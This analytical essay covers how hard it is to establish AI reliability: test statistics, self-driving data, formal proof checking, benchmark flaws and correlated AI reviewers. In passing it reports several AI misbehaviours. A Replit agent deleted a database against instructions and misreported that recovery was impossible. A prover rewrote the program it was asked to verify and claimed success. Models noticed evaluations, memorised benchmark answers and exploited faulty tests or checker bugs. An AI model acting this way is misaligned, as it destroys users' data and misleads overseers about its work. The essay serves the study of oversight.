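High stakes lower the failure rate that people can tolerate, but they don't make errors harder to see. In the formula for undetected harm, H = N(1 − *a*)(1 − *rd*)C, they raise only *C*, the average cost of a missed error. If the acceptable harm is fixed, the undetected error rate has to fall as *C* rises. Suppose a company gives a system 1,000 tasks and can afford to lose $400. It can accept an undetected error rate of 4% if a missed error costs $10, as in the opening example, but no more than 1 in 25,000 if a missed error costs $10,000.

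Slow or permanent harm also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases a day and makes an undetected error in about one of them. The operator can stop it after one or two errors if the damage shows the next day, but if the damage takes three months to show, the agent will have made about 90 errors before anyone learns of the first. If the harm is permanent, finding out doesn't help the people already affected. The operator therefore needs evidence that the system is reliable before putting it to use, and one obvious source is a long run of tests without a failure.

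### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To rule out a given failure rate at 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a system with that rate would get through them all only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)**

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. In other words, *n* trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that

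**p < 3/n**

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 100,000, it takes about 300,000. Showing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

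A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so testers who see one failure need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim as 3,000 trials without a failure. A system also has to be much more reliable than the claim requires to be likely to pass. If it fails once in 3,000 trials on average, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28,000 trials.

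Agent benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate the reliability that high-stakes work demands. The airline benchmark in the Princeton reliability study has 26 usable tasks, so even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 11% on similar tasks. Running each task five times doesn't produce 130 independent trials, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. The Princeton researchers' target for high-stakes autonomous work is 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, which would take 3,000 to 300,000 different tasks to demonstrate.

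The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only a share *d* of them, *n* trials with no noticed failures show only that *p* is below 3/(*nd*). At a detection rate of 20%, 3,000 such trials show a failure rate below 1 in 200, not 1 in 1,000. Errors that are hard to catch therefore weaken testing as well as review.

### Why tests cannot prove extreme reliability

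Engineers worked through this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

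Engineers might instead test for a shorter time, fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions and taking a vote doesn't remove the need for testing either, because different versions can fail on the same inputs.

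Debugging improves reliability more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command-and-control system whose estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between its 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

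Littlewood and Strigini calculated what a clean record should lead someone to expect if they knew nothing else about the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is

**t₀ / (t₀ + t)**

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99% chance of running for another 10 hours without failing, but only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failure.

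Engineers also know other things about their systems, such as how simple the design is and how well similar products have worked. Most of their confidence in a system's reliability has to come from that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, testers want to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but they can test it for only 1,000. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before the test.

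A system can be extremely reliable without anyone being able to prove it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good engineering may achieve the aviation target, but they argue that nobody would know until the system had been used extensively. They also do not consider the target excessive. At one failure per billion hours, a critical system used across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

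Designers can also structure a system so that no single program needs this level of proof. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Similarly, a bank could have a simple program block any payment above $500, whatever its AI agent requests. The bank would then have to prove only that the limit works, not that the agent never tries to send a million dollars.

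### Why the evidence is weaker for AI

AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Many AI systems also make important decisions less often than a flight computer, which processes about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day but could process a test input in a tenth of a second, testing it to the aviation target would take about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because it did not apply to real-time control, but it could apply to an AI system that gives a hospital one critical recommendation a day.

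Someone still has to decide whether each answer is right. Looking back at the earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, and that the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the program that marked the answers could be trusted. If an automatic marker wrongly passes some failures, running more trials won't correct the error.

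Frequent releases also limit how much evidence can build up about each model. According to Artificial Analysis, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Not every release replaces the last, and customers can sometimes keep an older model. But a company that switches models every seven weeks and checks 1,000 tasks a day can collect only 49,000 trials per model, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 16,000.

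Tests of an old version still provide some evidence about the updated one, but a small doubt about the update can outweigh it. Suppose long testing has shown that a model fails less than once in 100,000 tasks, and the developer is 99% sure that an update did no harm. If the remaining 1% is the chance that the update introduced a fault that makes the model fail one task in 100, the expected failure rate is at least 1 in 10,000, ten times the limit shown by testing.

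A developer's past success doesn't remove doubt about its next product. In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, if all *n* earlier products met a standard and nothing else is known, the next one has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of meeting it. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST, recommends retesting agents regularly because an update can change their reliability in ways that accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

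Tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose the test questions represent 99% of what customers ask, and the system answers all of those correctly but fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Its real failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, but a million tests drawn from the 99% would not reveal it. In ordinary software, too, Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. People can ask a language model for almost anything, so drawing a representative sample of requests is especially hard.

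A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a leading model often considered whether it might be in an evaluation. If a model recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, only 300 of 3,000 trials would provide evidence of how it behaves in real use. If the model passed them all, testers could conclude only that its failure rate was below 1%, rather than below 0.1%. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but testers can rely on the rule of three only if they can assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

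### Self-driving cars, where the evidence did build up

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show whether they were safer than human drivers. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, used American crash rates from 2013.

| Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
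|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries, 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes, 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The middle column follows from the rule of three. The figures in the last column are much larger because cars do crash, and it takes many crashes to tell two similar rates apart. These figures are based on cars that are 20% safer and a test with an 80% chance of showing it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. For cars only 5% safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that safer cars are harder to assess because they produce fewer crashes to count.

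"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. In September 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, published an analysis of more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The company reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

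Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. With that many crashes, chance alone would probably shift the 82% reduction by no more than about three percentage points either way. An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million Waymo miles.

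The evidence on deaths alone is much more limited. At the human rate in the table, we would expect about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries, which are more common.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which Waymo collected it. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the results may not carry over to a country road in the snow. The results also combine several years of changing software, so anyone who uses them to judge next year's car is assuming that the updates have not made it worse.

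Most of this evidence came from carrying passengers, so it could not have justified the first driverless trips. Waymo calls its road data "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to decide whether its cars are ready. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, later criticized Kalra and Paddock along similar lines. It argues that nobody would develop a car without extensive precautions, so a realistic analysis should assess how much the miles add to people's existing confidence. Even with this approach, strong claims remain hard to prove.

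Driving also suits this kind of measurement unusually well. An injury crash is hard to overlook, Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. A law firm that uses AI to summarise contracts may never learn which summaries were wrong or how often its own staff made the same mistakes, so it could process millions of pages without learning much about the AI's error rate.

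### How averages hide rare disasters

A failure rate treats all failures alike, so Rabanser and colleagues also measured how serious their agents' failures were. The language model that checked the airline runs for broken rules also rated each violation as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If a run contained several violations, only the worst counted. The safety score is then

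**safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)**

An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs (1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99). The weights treat four minor violations as equal to one severe one, which may be far from the real costs. If a minor violation costs an airline $25 and a severe one costs $1 million, the first agent costs it an average of $1 per run and the second $10,000.

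Different weights would fix that example, but the top weight also covers a very wide range of harm. Exposing one passenger's personal details and exposing every passenger's could both get a weight of 1. Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in this score as a separate warning instead of averaging it into overall reliability. But the score is an average too, so it can still hide a rare disaster. A buyer would learn more from the number of severe violations and a description of each.

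The study found that most violations were low or moderate in severity and that severe ones were rare. But a benchmark of 26 tasks is too small to show how rare they are. An agent that commits a severe violation in one task out of 50 would still have about a 59% chance of completing all 26 without one.

Even an average based on real costs can mislead people who estimate it from experience. If one system loses $100 in 1% of tasks and another loses $10 million once in 10 million tasks, both lose an average of $1 per task. After 100,000 tasks, the first will have lost about $100,000 over roughly 1,000 losses, and its owner will know its average cost quite precisely. The second will probably look free, because there is a 99% chance that it will have lost nothing.

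An insurer that covered thousands of such systems and knew their true failure rates could reasonably treat the two risks as equal. A small company could not, because it would survive many losses of $100 but perhaps not one of $10 million. The insurer's reasoning also fails if one fault affects many systems at once, which could happen if they all run on the same model.

A long record of success can also end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the Bell telephone network's switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime per year until a large outage in January 1990.

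### Three cases

News reports of AI failures can show that a type of harm is possible, but seldom how often it happens. They also differ in how much is known about the AI system's role in the harm.

Rabanser and colleagues note that in July 2025, an AI coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions forbade this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion. Jason Lemkin, the software investor using the agent, said it had told him that nobody could restore the data, which turned out to be wrong. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

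Lemkin noticed the loss quickly and recovered the data, which limited the harm. Princeton University's response to NIST says that being able to undo an agent's actions is especially important when nobody reviews them in advance. Undoing an action reduces *C* but doesn't make the error less likely. It works only if the operator knows that something has gone wrong and that recovery is possible, and by Lemkin's account the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

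A wrong answer about voting is less dramatic, but such answers could affect many more people. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, shortly before the US midterm elections, 14% of their answers about how, when or where to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT.

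Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the ordinary website. They disagree about whether the test matched real use, a problem that also limits other AI testing. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

The test counted wrong answers but didn't measure how many people they would keep from voting. Some voters would have checked an official website, and an outdated answer doesn't always stop someone from voting. But a person who trusts a wrong registration deadline may discover the mistake only after the real one has passed. Officials would also have trouble tracing the harm, because someone who doesn't vote leaves no record of why.

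The most serious case is also the least clear. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reports that the US military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at the same time.

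Nobody has publicly established what part AI played in choosing the school. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

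The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the main cause was an old record that still listed the building as a military site, a human analyst using that record might have made the same mistake. If officers had warnings but approved the target because the system recommended it, the failure would look more like the automation bias that researchers have found in doctors. The published accounts don't settle which of these happened, or whether both did. Even a full account of this strike would not give Maven's error rate, which would require checking the other targets too.

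## Proofs, tests and AI reviewers as checks

A stronger model's errors are often harder for a reader to spot, but some checks don't rely on a reader noticing them. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them, even if the factors were hard to find. Zhou and colleagues use the term "verification asymmetry" for cases like this, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In these cases, the detection rate *d* depends on the check, not on who or what produced the answer, so it can stay close to 100% as systems improve.

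Even a check with a mathematical guarantee can be faster than the original calculation. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (Strub, 2026) describes a method for certifying that a list includes every corner of a flat-faced shape, often one with many dimensions. Certifying a finished list was typically 1.5 to more than 5 times faster than producing it with a leading conventional program.

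### A counterexample anyone can check

One of the best-known AI results of 2026, on the Jacobian conjecture, was also one of the easiest to verify. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerned maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number at every point, a single polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

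In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. It takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and returns three others:

- **F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)**
- **F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)**
- **F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z**

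Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. For example, at the second point *xy* is −3/2, so F₁ is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2), which is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4.

Finding the map was far harder. The determinant of such a map could have 1,329 non-constant terms, by the counting method in Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), and all of them have to vanish. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

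Programs confirmed the result within a day. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof-checking program Isabelle and extended it to every dimension above three. They made no claim about two dimensions, where the question is still open.

Most mathematical results have no such short test. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians had to work through the argument to check it, according to OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. This takes experts time, and a long argument has many places where they could miss a mistake.

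### What a proof checker guarantees

Some counterexamples are far too large to test directly. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerned polytopes, the many-dimensional relatives of cubes and pyramids. It held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners never exceeds a fixed polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and faces. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading a 2010 online collaboration that tried to settle the question. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November 2026.

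In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports an AI model's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Nobody could write down such a polytope or count its edges, so the only way to check the result is to check the argument. Huiberts, who does research in this field, believed the result without looking at the proof because it came with a certificate from Lean.

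Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its small kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and from earlier results. An invalid step fails the check even if it is fluently written. The kernel guarantees the proof's validity, so an untrusted AI system can write the proof.

OpenAI also used Lean for its proof about matrix multiplication, released the same day. The ordinary method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ multiplications. By 2024, researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the paper is 111 pages long and depends on other new manuscripts, so it would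 be slow for a human referee to check.

People had already reproduced the easier half of the result, that a method with exponent 9/4 exists. OpenAI published that half in early October, and by the end of the month Shpilka (2026) had written an explanation for other researchers, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. An explanation like this helps mathematicians understand a result in a way that a certificate doesn't, but this one took weeks, and OpenAI is releasing results much faster than that. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue from 7 October, lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields.

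Not all of those papers have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of those without them may contain errors. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers after someone found a sign error. None of the three had a Lean proof.

Mathematicians have started to treat papers with a Lean proof differently from those without one. In early December, OpenAI released two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a central problem in geometry. One has a Lean proof. The other uses tools that Morrison had helped to invent, but it had no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" (Morrison, 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). Morrison was partly joking, but immediately started a project to formalise the argument.

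### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel that a different programmer had written in another language. Nanoda's bug was unrelated to Lean's. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour of the bug report.

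According to Lean's release notes (2026), someone could have used the bug to prove any statement, even a false one. An ordinary proof was unlikely to trigger it, because that required special code that bypassed Lean's usual checks. But training that rewards an AI system for every accepted proof could make such code more likely, much as agents have learned to exploit faulty tests.

In August, Lean's developers fixed another bug that let through a false proof. The proof got past nanoda too, though a third kernel probably would have rejected it. An OpenAI researcher had used the company's internal models to generate proofs that exploited the bug, so capable models can also help people find a checker's weaknesses.

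Lean's developers encourage people to write more independent kernels, because a disagreement between two of them can expose a bug. This approach fails when two kernels accept the same false proof, as in the August case. Even so, the kernel is a small program that many people inspect, and fixing it improves the check on every later proof, while there is no such general fix for a human referee's oversight.

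### Did it prove the right theorem?

A proof checker confirms that the formal statement is true, but people still have to decide whether it means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove a fact about every whole number above 5, and mistakenly adds the condition that the number is below 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean will accept a one-line proof. Lecture notes from MIT call this "specification risk".

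AI systems often prove the wrong theorem when they translate problems into formal statements themselves. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) describes a test of Aristotle, an automated prover for Lean, on 823 problems from a classic collection on mathematical analysis. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the original problems. At least 30% of the problems therefore ended with a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and Lean's kernel could not detect the error in any of them.

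Benchmarks for theorem provers have similar faults. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* examined five widely used ones and reported 4,833 possible problems. A program could confirm 398 of these, including false statements and others that, like the example above, were true only because nothing met their conditions.

A prover can also change the task. *Human Peer Review over Proof Assistants* (2026) repeats an example in which someone asked an AI system to verify a faulty sorting program. The system rewrote the program so it worked, proved the new version correct and reported success. The proof was valid for the new version, but the original program still had its bugs.

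These mismatches should be less dangerous for a famous conjecture, because experts know exactly what it says and can read a short formal statement even if the proof is enormous. For an earlier set of ten results from OpenAI, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counted twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages of argument. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that this is the main benefit of formal proof for supervising very capable systems, because it leaves people to check only the statements, the one part of the job that only they can do.

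Maier read the formal statement of the matrix result closely and found that it allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication, while the paper's theorem also allows division. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower it over infinite number systems. But the paper also gives a minimum number of operations for every size of matrix, and Lean has not checked that minimum.

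A Lean proof of a theorem also doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish between whether a formal proof represents the original theorem correctly and whether it follows the steps of the original proof. In the Poincaré result, for example, Lean's check of one route settles that the conjecture is false, but Morrison still doesn't know whether the other route works.

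Human proofs have gaps too. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) formalised a paper by three mathematicians without any help from AI, found many errors and omissions, and repaired them all. AI-written mathematics with a Lean proof may now be more trustworthy than much of the mathematics that people publish without one, provided someone has carefully read the statement of the result.

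### Software tests

Programmers can prove software correct in the same way. Amazon has done so for parts of Cedar, a system that decides who may access what, by writing a model of it in Lean. But someone first has to state precisely what the software should do, and for most software nobody has. Programmers rely on tests instead, which run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A set of tests is therefore a partial specification. A program can pass the tests and still fail on other inputs, and a good program can fail them because they check for something that wasn't in the task description.

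Both mistakes affected SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard benchmark for AI programming. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

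They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
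- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If models could pass these only by guessing the hidden requirements, the highest possible score without guessing would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so flawed tests may explain much of the remaining gap to 100%.

OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing a test is weak evidence of skill if the model may have memorised the answer.

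Tests can also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a system that scores 60% on the benchmark would write changes that maintainers would accept for about 30% of the tasks.

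Maintainers also reject working code that is hard to maintain or doesn't fit the project, so this result doesn't mean that half of the changes had undetected bugs. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, and METR points out that, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Newer benchmarks are meant to measure what maintainers want. In June, the coding-agent company Cognition introduced FrontierCode, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of criteria, such as whether the change breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison.

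With a score near 50% on hard problems, many changes are still flawed, and somebody has to catch them. FrontierCode can catch them because a maintainer has already written down what a good solution looks like. In everyday programming, nobody writes such criteria for each change, so a maintainer still has to read the code or ask another AI system to read it.

### When AI reviewers miss the same errors

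AI reviewers are cheap enough to check everything, and a company can use several. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 20% still get through. In general, if each reviewer misses a share *m*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

**share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)**

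The table applies this to a system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks, with two reviewers who each miss 20%.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

A weaker second reviewer can therefore be more useful than a stronger one if its blind spots differ more from the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 20% of errors, a second that misses 40% independently would cut the joint miss rate to 8%, while one that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, would cut it to 12%. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, a human reviewer added almost nothing to the classifier because the two tended to miss the same commands.

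Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for how good those models were.

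A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), compared more than 350 models and reached a similar result. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Some of the excess could come from wrong options that would tempt anyone. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

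A reviewer that solves the problem itself may make the same mistake as the author and approve the work. Stronger models' errors also tend to be harder to detect.

Choosing reviewers from different model families still seems worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and others in which checking across families was particularly effective, and the medical-image study described earlier found that models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide whether a Lean statement means what its author intended. It counts a translation as faithful only if Lean accepts it and two judges, one from OpenAI and one from Google, approve it.

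Requiring approval from two judges also increases false alarms. If each judge independently rejects 5% of good work, the pair rejects nearly 10%. A stronger reviewer doesn't always help. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was little better than a model with 7 billion parameters at filtering work when the work came from strong models, or when the problems were very easy or very hard.

These studies all used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact correlations may have changed. A company can measure the correlation between its own reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many each reviewer misses and how many both miss. It needs the second count because the combined miss rate can't be calculated from the two separate rates alone.

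### Giving reviewers new information

A reviewer who has only the answer and its explanation may be unable to find a subtle error. Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of giving the reviewer more information. Both edit the explanation after the model has written it, without changing the answer. Unlike prover–verifier training, neither changes the model.

For mathematics, they had the model solve the same problem several times. A second model compared the original solution with the alternatives, noted where the solutions conflicted, and rewrote the explanation to point out those doubtful steps. For factual questions, they split the explanation into separate claims and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label each one correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. They added a note beside each claim that had a problem.

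The table shows how the balanced verifiability score changed for explanations from three small models. On this score, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' scores started between 0.63 and 0.78.

| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Restyling only | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparing alternative solutions | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Adding outside fact checks | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

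Changing only the style of the solutions did not help. Numbered steps and simpler language lowered every model's score on grade-school problems, as formal wording had. Comparing solutions improved the score in every mathematical test, mostly by helping reviewers catch wrong answers. The score averages four groups of answers, two of which contain wrong answers. If the largest gain came entirely from those two groups, reviewers would have caught about 17 percentage points more of the wrong answers on average.

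The comparison method cannot expose a mistake the model makes every time. The method was unreliable on factual questions, perhaps because a disagreement about a fact doesn't show which version is true.

Outside fact checks supply that missing information, but in this study they came from a much stronger model, which could probably have answered many of the questions itself. Users of the best models have no stronger model to check them, so they would need another source of facts, such as a database or original documents. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether those would work as well. The raters were also small AI models, and people might respond differently to the notes.

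### Human time as the scarce resource

Automated checks reduce the work left for people but seldom remove it. Someone still has to read the formal statement, write the maintainer's criteria or supply reliable facts. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI improves, people's capacity to verify work will replace the ability to produce it as the limit on economic growth. They expect profits to move towards businesses that can confirm results or take financial responsibility for them.

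In Catalini and colleagues' cost formula, verification costs less the sooner the outcome is known. A proof checker shortens that wait in mathematics, but no program can do the same for a new medical treatment. Automated checking would therefore widen the gap in costs between fields instead of lowering costs everywhere. Catalini and colleagues warn that if AI takes over the routine work on which beginners train, fewer people will gain the experience to check difficult work later.

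They treat human time as nearly fixed, but formal proof tools can greatly increase how much an expert can check in an hour. Reading twelve statements takes much less time than refereeing 249 pages. Whether other fields can find similar savings is an open question that can't be answered from their model.

Even in mathematics, verified work can arrive faster than people can absorb it. A proof checker can confirm that a result is true, but people still have to notice that it matters. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the matrix multiplication paper also answered a second problem, open since the 1970s, about how large a circuit must be to test whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI had not noticed, and two outside mathematicians found the answer by reading the proof after publication.

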